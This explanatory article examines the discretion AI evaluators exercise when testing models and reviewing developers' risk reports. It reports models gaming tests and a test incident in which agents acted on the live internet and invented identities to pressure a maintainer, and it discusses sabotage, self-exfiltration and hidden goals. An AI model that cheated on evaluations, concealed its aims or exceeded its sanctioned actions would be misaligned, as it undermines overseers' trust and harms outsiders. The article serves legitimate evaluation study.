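# Evaluator discretion in AI audits and government testing institutes

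## What is evaluator discretion, and who exercises it over AI systems?

Evaluator discretion is the freedom of a person testing or auditing an AI system to choose between verdicts or methods when the written criteria permit more than one. Governments, AI developers and the public use these tests to learn whether a new model could help someone break into computers or build a weapon, or could escape its operators' control. The criteria seldom settle these questions alone, so the result depends partly on who applies them.

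METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, ran into the problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR reports the results of such tests as a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

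Someone then had to decide how to score the cheated runs. METR's usual practice is to mark them as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding them gave 71 hours but left several of the longest and most informative tasks with no data, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes pushed the figure past 270 hours, far outside the range in which the tasks measure anything reliably. Each treatment has some justification. A model that extracts the answer key has not done the assigned work, but it has shown real skill, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, although both are based on the same model behaviour.

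METR did not call any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that the model had not reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. The inference is reasonable, but another evaluator could have declined to give a verdict, without breaking any written criterion, because the main measurement had failed and much of the remaining evidence came from the company under test.

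Staff at CAISI, as the US government's testing centre was then called, faced a similar question on a smaller scale. They examined transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the model must find a hidden string of text. OpenAI's GPT-5 had found the answer or a walkthrough online three times, and its o3 model had done so once. The staff classed these as unintended solutions. Security analysts routinely look things up at work, so that classification makes sense only if the test is meant to measure unaided skill, which the evaluator has to decide.

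### Discretion in law and public administration

In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis held that public officers have discretion wherever the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose what to do, or to do nothing. He wrote "effective" to include what officials can do in practice as well as what the law authorises. An official who never opens a file has also made a decision. METR exercised discretion when it chose to concentrate on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities and give less attention to its alignment, meaning whether its aims and conduct match what its makers intend, on the grounds that capability does more to limit the risk of catastrophe from current models. That choice shaped what the evaluation could find before testing began.

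Evaluator discretion is narrower than discretion in Davis's sense because it covers only choices that the criteria permit. It excludes hiding a bad result, which breaks the criteria, and miscounting, which is a mistake.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, used the example of a sergeant to distinguish weak from strong discretion. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced soldiers on patrol has weak discretion, because he must follow the order but has to judge who is most experienced, which is hard to compare. A sergeant who may take any five has strong discretion, because nothing in the order governs the choice, although it can still be foolish or unfair. Dworkin also described a second weak sense of discretion, in which nobody can reverse an official's decision.

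METR exercised weak discretion when it made its finding on the Critical level, because OpenAI's framework supplied a test and METR had to judge whether the model met it. Scoring the runs in which the model cheated came closer to strong discretion, since no outside authority prescribes how to do it and METR is free to change its own practice. Critics can therefore argue that METR misread OpenAI's threshold, but they can challenge the scoring only as unreasonable or inconsistent with METR's past practice.

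Davis and Dworkin both treat discretion as room to choose within limits. *Understanding Discretion*, a thesis chapter written for a study of prosecutors, rejects that view and defines discretion as the act of reaching a reasoned decision about what to do. The objection has some force for AI testing. Two evaluators may have equal room to choose, but one may publish reasons that a reader can check while the other publishes only a score. But the older view has a practical advantage, because anyone can read the criteria before an evaluator has decided anything and see how much room they leave.

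How much discretion an evaluator has depends largely on whether the criterion is a rule or a standard. A rule, such as a limit of 50 mg of a substance per tablet, fixes in advance what passes. Under a standard, such as the requirement that a product be reasonably safe, the evaluator must judge what passes.

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, social workers and others who use such judgment in dealing directly with the public. He called them street-level bureaucrats and argued that their case-by-case decisions, together with the routines they adopt to cope with their workload, become the policy in practice. For example, if the speed limit on a road is 50 but police stop nobody driving below 57, drivers will soon learn to treat 57 as the limit, although no legislature chose it.

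AI evaluators resemble these officials only in part. A social worker sees many clients and can grant or refuse them something they need, whereas an AI evaluator deals with a handful of companies and usually cannot impose anything on them. Many evaluators are not officials. But a decision can become policy in the same way with few clients as with many. If the few organisations that measure time horizons all score cheating as failure, a reader who sees "11 hours" in a headline is relying on that convention, probably without knowing it.

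### Evaluations, audits and inspections

People in the field use the words "evaluation", "audit" and "inspection" loosely. An evaluation measures something. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe AI evaluations as a way to assess and compare how models perform on different tasks, for the benefit of developers, users and independent testers. An audit compares a company, system or claim with stated criteria and reports a conclusion to someone else, as when an accountant signs off a firm's books. In an inspection, an official with legal authority, such as a restaurant hygiene officer, examines a place, product or set of records to see whether someone has complied with the law, and can often order a correction.

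One piece of work can fall into more than one of these categories. METR was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol when it computed a time horizon for the model, but judging the model against OpenAI's threshold was much closer to an audit. Evaluators exercise discretion mostly in choosing the method, and auditors mostly in interpreting the criteria. An inspector also has to decide how to respond to a breach, which for a restaurant inspector can mean anything from giving an informal warning to closing the kitchen.

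### Who evaluates AI systems at the end of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in November 2023, tests advanced models before their release. It depends on the companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to compel access, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. This weakness became clear in September 2026, when, according to press reports the paper cites, the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

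Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The remit also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an unusual duty for a testing body. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI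 Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners.

CAISSI's standing within the government is unsettled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says that the centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, and relays a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials said that the White House had informally asked the centre's staff to report there. Some critics fear that this could alter or mute its findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money.

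The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses.

All three of these jurisdictions belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the other seven members as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network agrees on good practice and publishes guidance, which its members and outside evaluators do not have to follow.

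METR is the non-profit whose verdicts appear most often in this field's public record. Besides running tests, it has reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, as METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that its models pose no more than a stated level of risk. METR works by agreement with the companies. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality contract, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but it also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

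Commercial firms sell similar services. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention Apollo Research and Faculty AI in Britain, and propose that the national accreditation service certify firms that meet requirements AISI would help write. A commercial auditor's authority comes from its contract with the client, except in audits that some state and EU laws require. Developers also test their own models, and their staff make many of the same choices as outside evaluators.

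### Why the criteria leave so much open

This is partly because the risks are new. ABC News draws a comparison with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards. Engineers can compare a dummy's readings with the injuries people have suffered in real crashes. Nobody has a comparable record for a catastrophic loss of control, in which an AI system acts and nobody can stop it, so nobody knows which test results would predict one.

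Evaluators may even have to judge whether a finding is reassuring or worrying. METR took GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour as a somewhat reassuring sign about OpenAI, because the company had detected it and shared the incidents. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who sees fewer incidents in a new model therefore has to decide whether the model behaves better or is better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR thinks evaluators cannot settle this by testing before release unless they have deep access to the developer's internal systems.

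The thresholds are also vague, and it is hard to make them precise without making them useless. OpenAI's framework sets its Critical level for self-improvement at a model that could fully automate AI research. One indicator is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, but this does not specify which scientists, at what work or by how much. A more exact indicator is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An evaluator with only a few weeks before a model's release cannot observe that, and is left with the vaguer indicator. CAISI's remit is looser still, since it refers to capabilities that "may pose risks to national security" without specifying how large a risk must be to matter.

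Replacing such wording with a test score is also hard because the systems change quickly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its newly expanded task suite as nearly saturated, with the strongest models already solving most of it, and called for longer tasks. Four months later METR was using the same suite on GPT-5.6 Sol. A threshold written as a score on those tasks would have been out of date within the year. General wording lasts longer, but someone has to interpret it again for each new model.

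Unlike judges and tax inspectors, who also work with vague standards, AI evaluators have few earlier decisions by colleagues to consult, and confidentiality agreements keep some of the details secret. In August 2026 members of Congress asked why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. Guidance on method is also recent. The international network finished its first best-practice document only in July 2026, and members were still publishing papers on basic matters such as what an evaluator should disclose and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model alone. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on CAISSI's draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

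## At which steps of a model test does the evaluator have to choose?

In a capability test, an evaluator gives an AI model a set of tasks and reports how many it solved. Before the first run, the evaluator must decide what to test, which tasks to use, how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well, how many attempts to allow and under what conditions. After the runs, the evaluator must decide which ones to discard, how to grade the rest, where to set the threshold and how to word the result. Many of these choices raise or lower the score in ways the evaluator can predict.

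Two official documents offer guidance on automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers. CAISI released the first, a draft called NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices, mainly for technical staff. The practices cover setting objectives, choosing benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed the second document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It builds on the American draft and gives more specific advice to outside evaluators.

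### The question and the tasks

The network asks evaluators to specify before testing why they are running the test and exactly what they mean to measure, and to include this in their report. The purpose affects every later choice. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help a determined attacker should try to get the best performance they can from it, while someone checking a customer-service tool should prompt it as an ordinary customer would. The same model will usually score higher in the first test, even when both evaluators do their work correctly.

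An evaluator can also answer the wrong question accurately. New York City requires outside bias audits of software that screens job applicants. *Regulatory Policies on Ethics Evaluations for Large-Scale AI Systems* (Gupta, 2025) notes that auditors can show compliance by reporting the percentage of candidates the software selected from each race and gender category. Nothing indicates that they have controlled for other differences between candidates, such as education. A reader can learn from those percentages whether selection rates differ between groups, but not whether the software treats similar candidates alike. According to AISI's summary, France's evaluation institute advises evaluators who are short of time or money to avoid such mismatches by first working out what decision the test will inform and which results would change it.

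The evaluator next chooses the tasks. Easier tasks raise the score, and a set that is extremely easy or extremely hard is useless for comparing models. The network tells evaluators to check the range of difficulty, inspect individual items by hand where possible, and consider contamination, which occurs when the test's questions or format appeared in the model's training. Contamination raises the score without a matching gain in ability. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk but also prevents outsiders from judging their quality.

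Automating the grading narrows the choice of tasks further, because evaluators then tend to pick abilities that a machine can score. A program can easily check whether a model found the hidden string of text at the end of a hacking challenge, but it can't easily judge the quality of a plan for a long intrusion, which may matter more to someone worried about real attacks. If models do better on tasks with a checkable answer, a test of such tasks will overstate their general ability. The network therefore wants evaluators to treat automation as a separate decision and to ask whether it distorts what they set out to measure.

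Whoever selects the tasks also determines much of what the result can support. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a paper from December 2024, argues that evaluators can make statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set, but that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do through better prompts, more suitable settings, tools and repeated attempts. More elicitation generally raises the score. An evaluator who stops after one clumsy prompt may report that the model lacks an ability it has. When the test is meant to detect a threat, this mistake is more dangerous than overstating the model's abilities.

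The opposite mistake is to tune the prompts so closely to particular tasks that the model does better on them than it would on new ones. To prevent this, the network recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets. The evaluator experiments freely on perhaps two to five tasks, then adjusts prompts and settings on a tuning set of 70–80% of the tasks, and uses the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The network calls failure to keep tuning and final data apart "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

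This precaution makes the final score less precise. If a benchmark has 100 tasks, the score would be based on about 25, which roughly doubles its margin of error compared with using all 100. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more, so an evaluator with a small benchmark has to decide how much precision to give up for protection against overfitting.

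Settings affect a model's score, as prompts do. Higher reasoning effort, which lets a model work for longer before it answers, generally improves performance and costs more. The company that serves the model may run a compressed version or allow the model less text to work with, and either can lower the score. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

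The evaluator has to choose a computing budget, and its size affects the results. In 2026 AISI reported that raising the usual caps on computing changed the capability it measured, the difficulty of the tasks that AI agents could solve and how fast the leading models appeared to be improving. An agent is a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself. In joint work with Irregular, a private evaluator, AISI also found that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do in hacking tasks. A cap that looks like a minor administrative choice can therefore make a model seem less capable, and a series of tests under the same cap can give a misleading picture of how fast models are improving.

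The network wants evaluators to log all these adjustments, recording each change to the protocol, their reason for it and its effect on the results, as well as the settings they tried and dropped. Without the log, a reader who sees the final prompt cannot know whether the evaluator tried three versions or three hundred, or stopped as soon as the score looked right. Evaluators still have to decide how much tuning is enough, but the log lets others see that decision and disagree with it.

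### The number of attempts

Models often fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, so the score can depend heavily on how the evaluator combines attempts. Under the "pass@k" rule, a task counts as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so the score cannot fall as k grows. An evaluator can instead average over all attempts or require most of them to succeed.

The right rule depends on who would use the model and the consequences of a failure. An attacker who can try a hundred times and immediately see whether a break-in has worked needs only one success, so pass@k suits a test of that threat. A hospital that relies on a model to check prescriptions needs it to work nearly every time. A high pass@k score would be falsely reassuring for that use, and the evaluator might instead count only tasks that the model solves on every attempt. The network asks evaluators to choose a rule that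 fits what they are trying to measure and to state which rule they chose. The distinction also came up in the comments on the American draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents.

### Tools, internet access and safeguards

Tools such as a code editor or a web browser usually raise the score. Internet access can raise it by letting a model either download software that any human attacker would use or look up the answer, as GPT-5 did in the hacking challenges that CAISI's staff reviewed. An evaluator may want to distinguish between these two uses.

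Developers usually fit their public models with filters that block dangerous requests. Switching the filters off raises the measured capability because the model no longer fails tasks by being blocked. Leaving them on comes closer to measuring what a member of the public could get from the product. Results without filters are more useful to someone who fears that the filters will fail or the model will be stolen, while results with filters are more useful to someone deciding whether the product is safe to sell. The network asks evaluators to report whether safeguards were on, justify the choice and describe any attempt to bypass them. Some evaluators don't have this choice, since a developer may decline to provide a version without filters.

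The test environment can also affect behaviour in less predictable ways. A model may act differently if something in the task suggests that it is being tested, and this could raise or lower its score. Evaluators can report the cases in which a model remarks on being tested, but a model may notice without saying so, and nobody yet has a good way to measure unspoken awareness.

### Discarded runs

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a server crash, an error in the prompt, or an impossible task. Counting these runs as failures lowers the score unfairly, but discarding them gives the evaluator some control over the result, because the evaluator must judge which runs are faulty.

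Evaluators can bias a score without intending to. The network advises them to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and odd outputs. This is sensible for finding bugs, but an evaluator who reads failures more closely than successes will find more faulty runs among the failures, and removing those runs will raise the score. Rerunning only the failed tasks has a similar effect, since the model gets a second attempt only at tasks it failed. An evaluator can avoid both problems by deciding in advance what counts as a faulty run and checking every run against that definition, whatever the outcome.

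Successes need the same scrutiny because models cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model scores lower if the evaluator counts such runs as failures than if it accepts them as successes, as METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The network recommends measures against cheating, such as cutting internet access where the task does not need it and scanning transcripts with software, but it does not prescribe how to score a run in which the model has cheated.

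### Graders and rubrics

When a task has one correct answer, a simple program can compare the model's output with it. A strict program will reject correct answers that are in an unexpected format, which lowers the score. Open-ended tasks need a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains, and a grader to apply it. The grader is often another language model. A generous rubric or a lenient grader raises the score.

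The network gives its firmest advice on grading. It says evaluators comparing models should use the same rubric and grader for all of them, even if they adapt the prompts to each model. They should also check an automated grader against human judgments on a representative sample of answers, and keep the grader's logs. If a model has graded 2,000 answers, for example, people might grade 100 of them separately and see how often the verdicts match. The network also suggests using several graders or rubrics and calculating inter-rater agreement, which is how often graders working separately reach the same verdict on the same answer.

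This check is worth doing, but its value depends on the human graders. If two experts read the rubric differently, a machine that matches one of them only applies that expert's standard at scale. The sample has to be large enough to include borderline answers, on which graders are likely to differ, and more than one person should grade it.

The network also accepts that evaluators may need to revise a rubric after seeing early answers, because a model can produce a good solution that nobody foresaw. By then, the evaluator knows whether a revision would raise or lower the score, so logging changes is at least as important for rubrics as for prompts.

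### The cut-off and the wording

Evaluators sometimes have to set the cut-off score at which a model counts as dangerous, or interpret a vague one. With a lower cut-off, more of the same models count as dangerous. Evaluators who face this choice often look for human scores to compare with, and the network points out that without them it is hard to tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. But evaluators also have to choose which people to compare the model with, since it may score higher than first-year students and lower than specialists on the same tasks.

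In the last step, the evaluator chooses how to word the result. "The model solved 37 of 100 tasks" reports what happened. "The model did not reach the threshold" adds a verdict based on a particular scoring rule, and "the model cannot carry out such attacks" claims much more than the test can show. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a success proves that the model has at least that much ability. A failure sets no upper limit, because better prompting or another attempt might have succeeded. "We did not find" is therefore easier to defend than "it cannot", though a hurried reader may take the two to mean the same.

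The evaluator also decides how much detail to publish. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive material such as data on chemical or biological hazards and effective ways to defeat safeguards. Outsiders will therefore likely be least able to check the tests on the most serious subjects.

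### A worked example

Suppose that a model faces 100 tasks. On each attempt it solves 30 of them with probability 0.9, another 20 with probability 0.4 and the remaining 50 with probability 0.05. With one attempt at each task, the expected number solved is

30 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.05 = 27 + 8 + 2.5 = 37.5.

The model is the same in every row of the table. Suppose that the policy in force treats a score of 50% as a cause for concern. If the evaluator discards ten failed runs as faulty, dividing the expected 37.5 successes by 90 instead of 100 raises the score to 41.7%. If a task counts as solved when any of three attempts succeeds, the chance of solving it becomes 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the chance on a single attempt. That chance is 0.999 for the easy tasks, 0.784 for the middle group and about 0.143 for the hard ones, so the expected number of tasks solved is 52.8.

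| Scoring rule | Expected score | Against a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All of three attempts succeed | 23.2% | Below |
| At least two of three succeed | 36.6% | Below |
| One attempt | 37.5% | Below |
| One attempt, ten failed runs discarded | 41.7% | Below |
| Any of three attempts succeeds | 52.8% | Above |
| Any of ten attempts succeeds | 69.9% | Above |

Half of the gain from allowing three attempts comes from the 20 tasks in the middle group, which the model can solve, but not reliably. A model that either always or never solved each task would get the same score under every rule about attempts. The evaluator's choice therefore affects scores most when a model is just acquiring an ability, which is also when a warning would be most useful.

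Small choices can also combine to change the verdict. If a task counts as solved when either of two attempts succeeds, the expected score is 47.4%, still below the threshold. If the evaluator also discards ten unsolved tasks as faulty, the score rises above the threshold to 52.6%. The evaluator could defend each choice separately, and neither would have changed the verdict alone.

Chance does not explain the gap between the rules. If the evaluator cares only about these 100 tasks, luck in the single attempts gives a 95% range of about 31% to 44%. If the tasks stand for a larger set of similar ones, luck in which tasks were drawn widens the range to about 28% to 47%. Neither range reaches 50%. But if the threshold were 45%, the model would fall clearly below it only under the first range, so the evaluator also has to choose how to state the uncertainty. CAISI tested a more elaborate statistical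 method on results from 22 models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

A threshold of "50%" means little unless it also specifies the number of attempts and how to treat faulty runs. Otherwise the evaluator decides these, possibly after seeing the scores.

### When test conditions harm outsiders

All the choices so far affect what people believe about a model, but some also affect people who have nothing to do with the test. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran seven models on them, 122 runs in total, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in ten of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In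 the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

AISI had a good reason for each setting. It wanted to know the most the models could do, and real attackers use the internet. Both settings were also common practice among evaluators of advanced models. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models, and the settings then became a default. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved.

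Other choices made things worse. In several runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by the intended route. The error does not fully explain what happened, because in some runs the agent had the necessary instructions and still went outside the test. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised AISI's technical report, notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI says such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models trained to behave well. General security monitoring, rather than anything designed to watch the test as it ran, picked up unusual traffic and raised the alarm.

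Gupta describes the decision as a trade-off between the information an evaluation yields and the harm it may cause, and gives the example of Tesla testing driverless systems on public roads. In both model evaluations and road tests, the evaluator gains the information while strangers bear much of the risk. An evaluator who thinks only about measuring capability well will tend to choose the more permissive setting.

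Removing internet access altogether would also make some tests less realistic. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* defends controlled access as sometimes critical to a realistic test, since real attackers are online, but traces most of the problems the company found to its internet access controls. In most cases, the models had believed they were in a simulation. When a realistic simulation is connected to the real internet, an agent has few clues for telling the two apart.

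AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. On October 1 it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened control over internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which was previously the default in these tests. They are also meant to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, to limit in advance what it could do, and to check that the intended solution works. AISI has also worked on how its teams make decisions about risk during evaluations, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

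Under these changes, evaluators still choose the test conditions but must give a reason for choosing the riskier option. If the changes give agents less freedom online, a new model could score lower than an older one partly because of the restrictions, and evaluators will have to allow for this when they compare results from before and after the change.

### What the guidance leaves out

AISI's incident occurred in a test of AI agents, which the network expressly excludes from its document. Many of the document's practices also apply to agents, but agent tests raise further problems, such as how to build the software through which the model acts and how to seal off the model's environment. AISI says the network intends to give agents particular attention in its next round of guidance.

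The document also does not cover how to design new tests, assess a model's expert skills, or measure uplift. It leaves out red-teaming, in which testers attack a system's safeguards to find weaknesses, and propensity tests, which try to measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The network focused on automated tests because it expects them to be among the first that new outside evaluators run, and it wants to help evaluators run them effectively.

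But the omitted areas are the ones where evaluators rely most on judgment. A red team invents its own attacks and decides when to give up, so its failure to break a safeguard means little to a reader who does not know how skilled it was or how long it tried. In a propensity test, the evaluator writes the situation that might lead the model to misbehave. After the July incident, AISI built simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had. That comparison is informative because the models faced the same evaluation, but how well the results predict the frequency of such behaviour in ordinary use depends on how closely the simulations resemble it.

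The largest omission is the interpretation of results. NIST's draft has a part on analysing and reporting them, but a well-reported score doesn't establish how dangerous a model is. An evaluator who has followed every recommendation in both documents might report that a model solved 52.8% of its tasks within three attempts, with a full log, a checked grader and a realistic margin of error. Someone must then decide whether a model with that score could cause serious harm, given who might use it and what protections surround it. Developers now answer that question in written risk reports, and outside reviewers have to judge whether their arguments hold.

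## How does a reviewer reach a verdict on a developer's risk report?

The reviewer of a risk report judges an argument the developer has already made. The reviewer has to decide whether the evidence is sound, whether the conclusion follows from it, and whether the conclusion is true. The best-documented examples are METR's reviews of reports by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR published its ratings and most of its reasons, so readers can see much of how individual objections led to the final verdict.

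### What a risk report claims

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* covers Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released in early 2026. Sabotage here means that a model uses its extensive access inside an organisation, on its own initiative, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. For example, the model might alter the results of safety research. Anthropic concludes that this risk is "very low but not negligible".

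It supports this conclusion with four claims:

- Its training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
- Its alignment tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
- The model's limited ability to reason unseen and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's security and monitoring.

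Anthropic then works through eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company's control.

Anthropic had promised a report of this kind for every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, because it did not want compliance with its own safety policy to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". But the report still requires subjective assessment, because someone has to judge its argument, which is much longer than a capability finding.

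A reviewer of a risk report can ask only whether the developer has described the risk correctly, not whether the system meets a required level of safety. Engineers in some other industries write "safety cases", which argue that a system does meet such a level, so a reviewer can check that claim. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) avoids the term "safety case" because it describes the existing level of risk without arguing that it meets a level set in advance. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) adds that safety cases elsewhere draw on decades of statistics, which AI safety does not have.

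### What METR received

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has two versions, one covering the draft Anthropic sent on February 11 and one covering the revision it sent on March 3. METR read the unredacted text, including five passages Anthropic withheld from the public. It also read a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which checks such reports internally, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR added its own time-horizon measurement for Opus 4.6 and preliminary results from tests it had not released.

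METR also reviewed Anthropic's redactions. It asked what kind of text the company had removed and how much, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the company had reasonably balanced its legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency, and whether any removed text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic cited intellectual property for four redactions and public safety for the fifth. METR found that one of the first four contained commercially sensitive material but no intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the public-safety label. It accepted all five redactions, although it thought Anthropic could publish some information from one of them with little downside.

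These tests do not cover information that Anthropic gave METR in private correspondence and that does not appear in any version of the report. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published this information, some of which changed METR's ratings.

### The rating scheme

METR rated the report's major claims on three dimensions. "Adequacy of information" covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly and left no gaps that it could easily have filled. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic is realistic about the strength of its evidence. "Agreement with claim" covers whether METR believes that the evidence strongly supports the claim. For this last rating, METR counts evidence "in this report or from other sources", so it can agree with a claim that the report fails to establish.

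METR also rated the severity of each objection. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim but, in METR's view, does not overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect the key conclusion. One significant issue is enough to lower a claim's rating on the relevant dimension from "Sufficient" to "Significant issue(s)".

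The scheme is partly circular because it defines an issue's severity by its effect on the conclusion. A reviewer must decide whether the conclusion still holds before labelling an issue significant or critical, so the label reflects the verdict as much as it supports it. METR does not define its agreement labels ("Agree", "Mostly agree" and "Uncertain").

### From the ratings to the verdict

In the March version, METR rated 15 claims. It rated the information for 14 of them, all as sufficient, but found significant issues with the rigor of seven claims. It agreed with ten claims, mostly agreed with four, and was "Uncertain" about one, the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests.

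METR had two main reasons for this doubt. First, it expected that the model could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour. Second, METR knew that the alignment tests had missed some mild misbehaviour, which meant they might have missed something worse. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models.

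This doubt weakened other parts of the argument. It relied on the alignment tests for three of the eight pathways, and METR only "mostly" agreed that those pathways contribute little risk. METR fully agreed that the tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but that result is much less reassuring if the model could have hidden its goals.

METR still agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It gave no rule for combining the ratings, and different simple rules would have produced different verdicts. Judging the argument by its weakest claim would have given "Uncertain", while a majority vote would have given "Agree". METR instead weighed the claims by their importance, which is sensible, but it did not publish the weights.

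An example with invented numbers shows how a verdict can survive serious doubt about one claim. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 10% chance that it could then hide them from the tests, and a 1% chance that it would then defeat the safeguards and cause a catastrophe. The combined risk is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

A reviewer who distrusts the tests might raise the second figure to 50%, which gives a risk of 1 in 4,000. That is five times the first reviewer's estimate, but both reviewers could call their results "very low". METR's review does not define the phrase as a probability, so readers cannot tell how much more doubt about the tests would have changed the verdict.

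### Where METR used discretion

The boundary between significant and critical issues matters most, because a critical issue would put the report's conclusion in question. The same flaw can fall on either side, depending on what else the reviewer knows. METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists no critical issues. But METR adds that without evidence from outside the report, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been reassuring enough.

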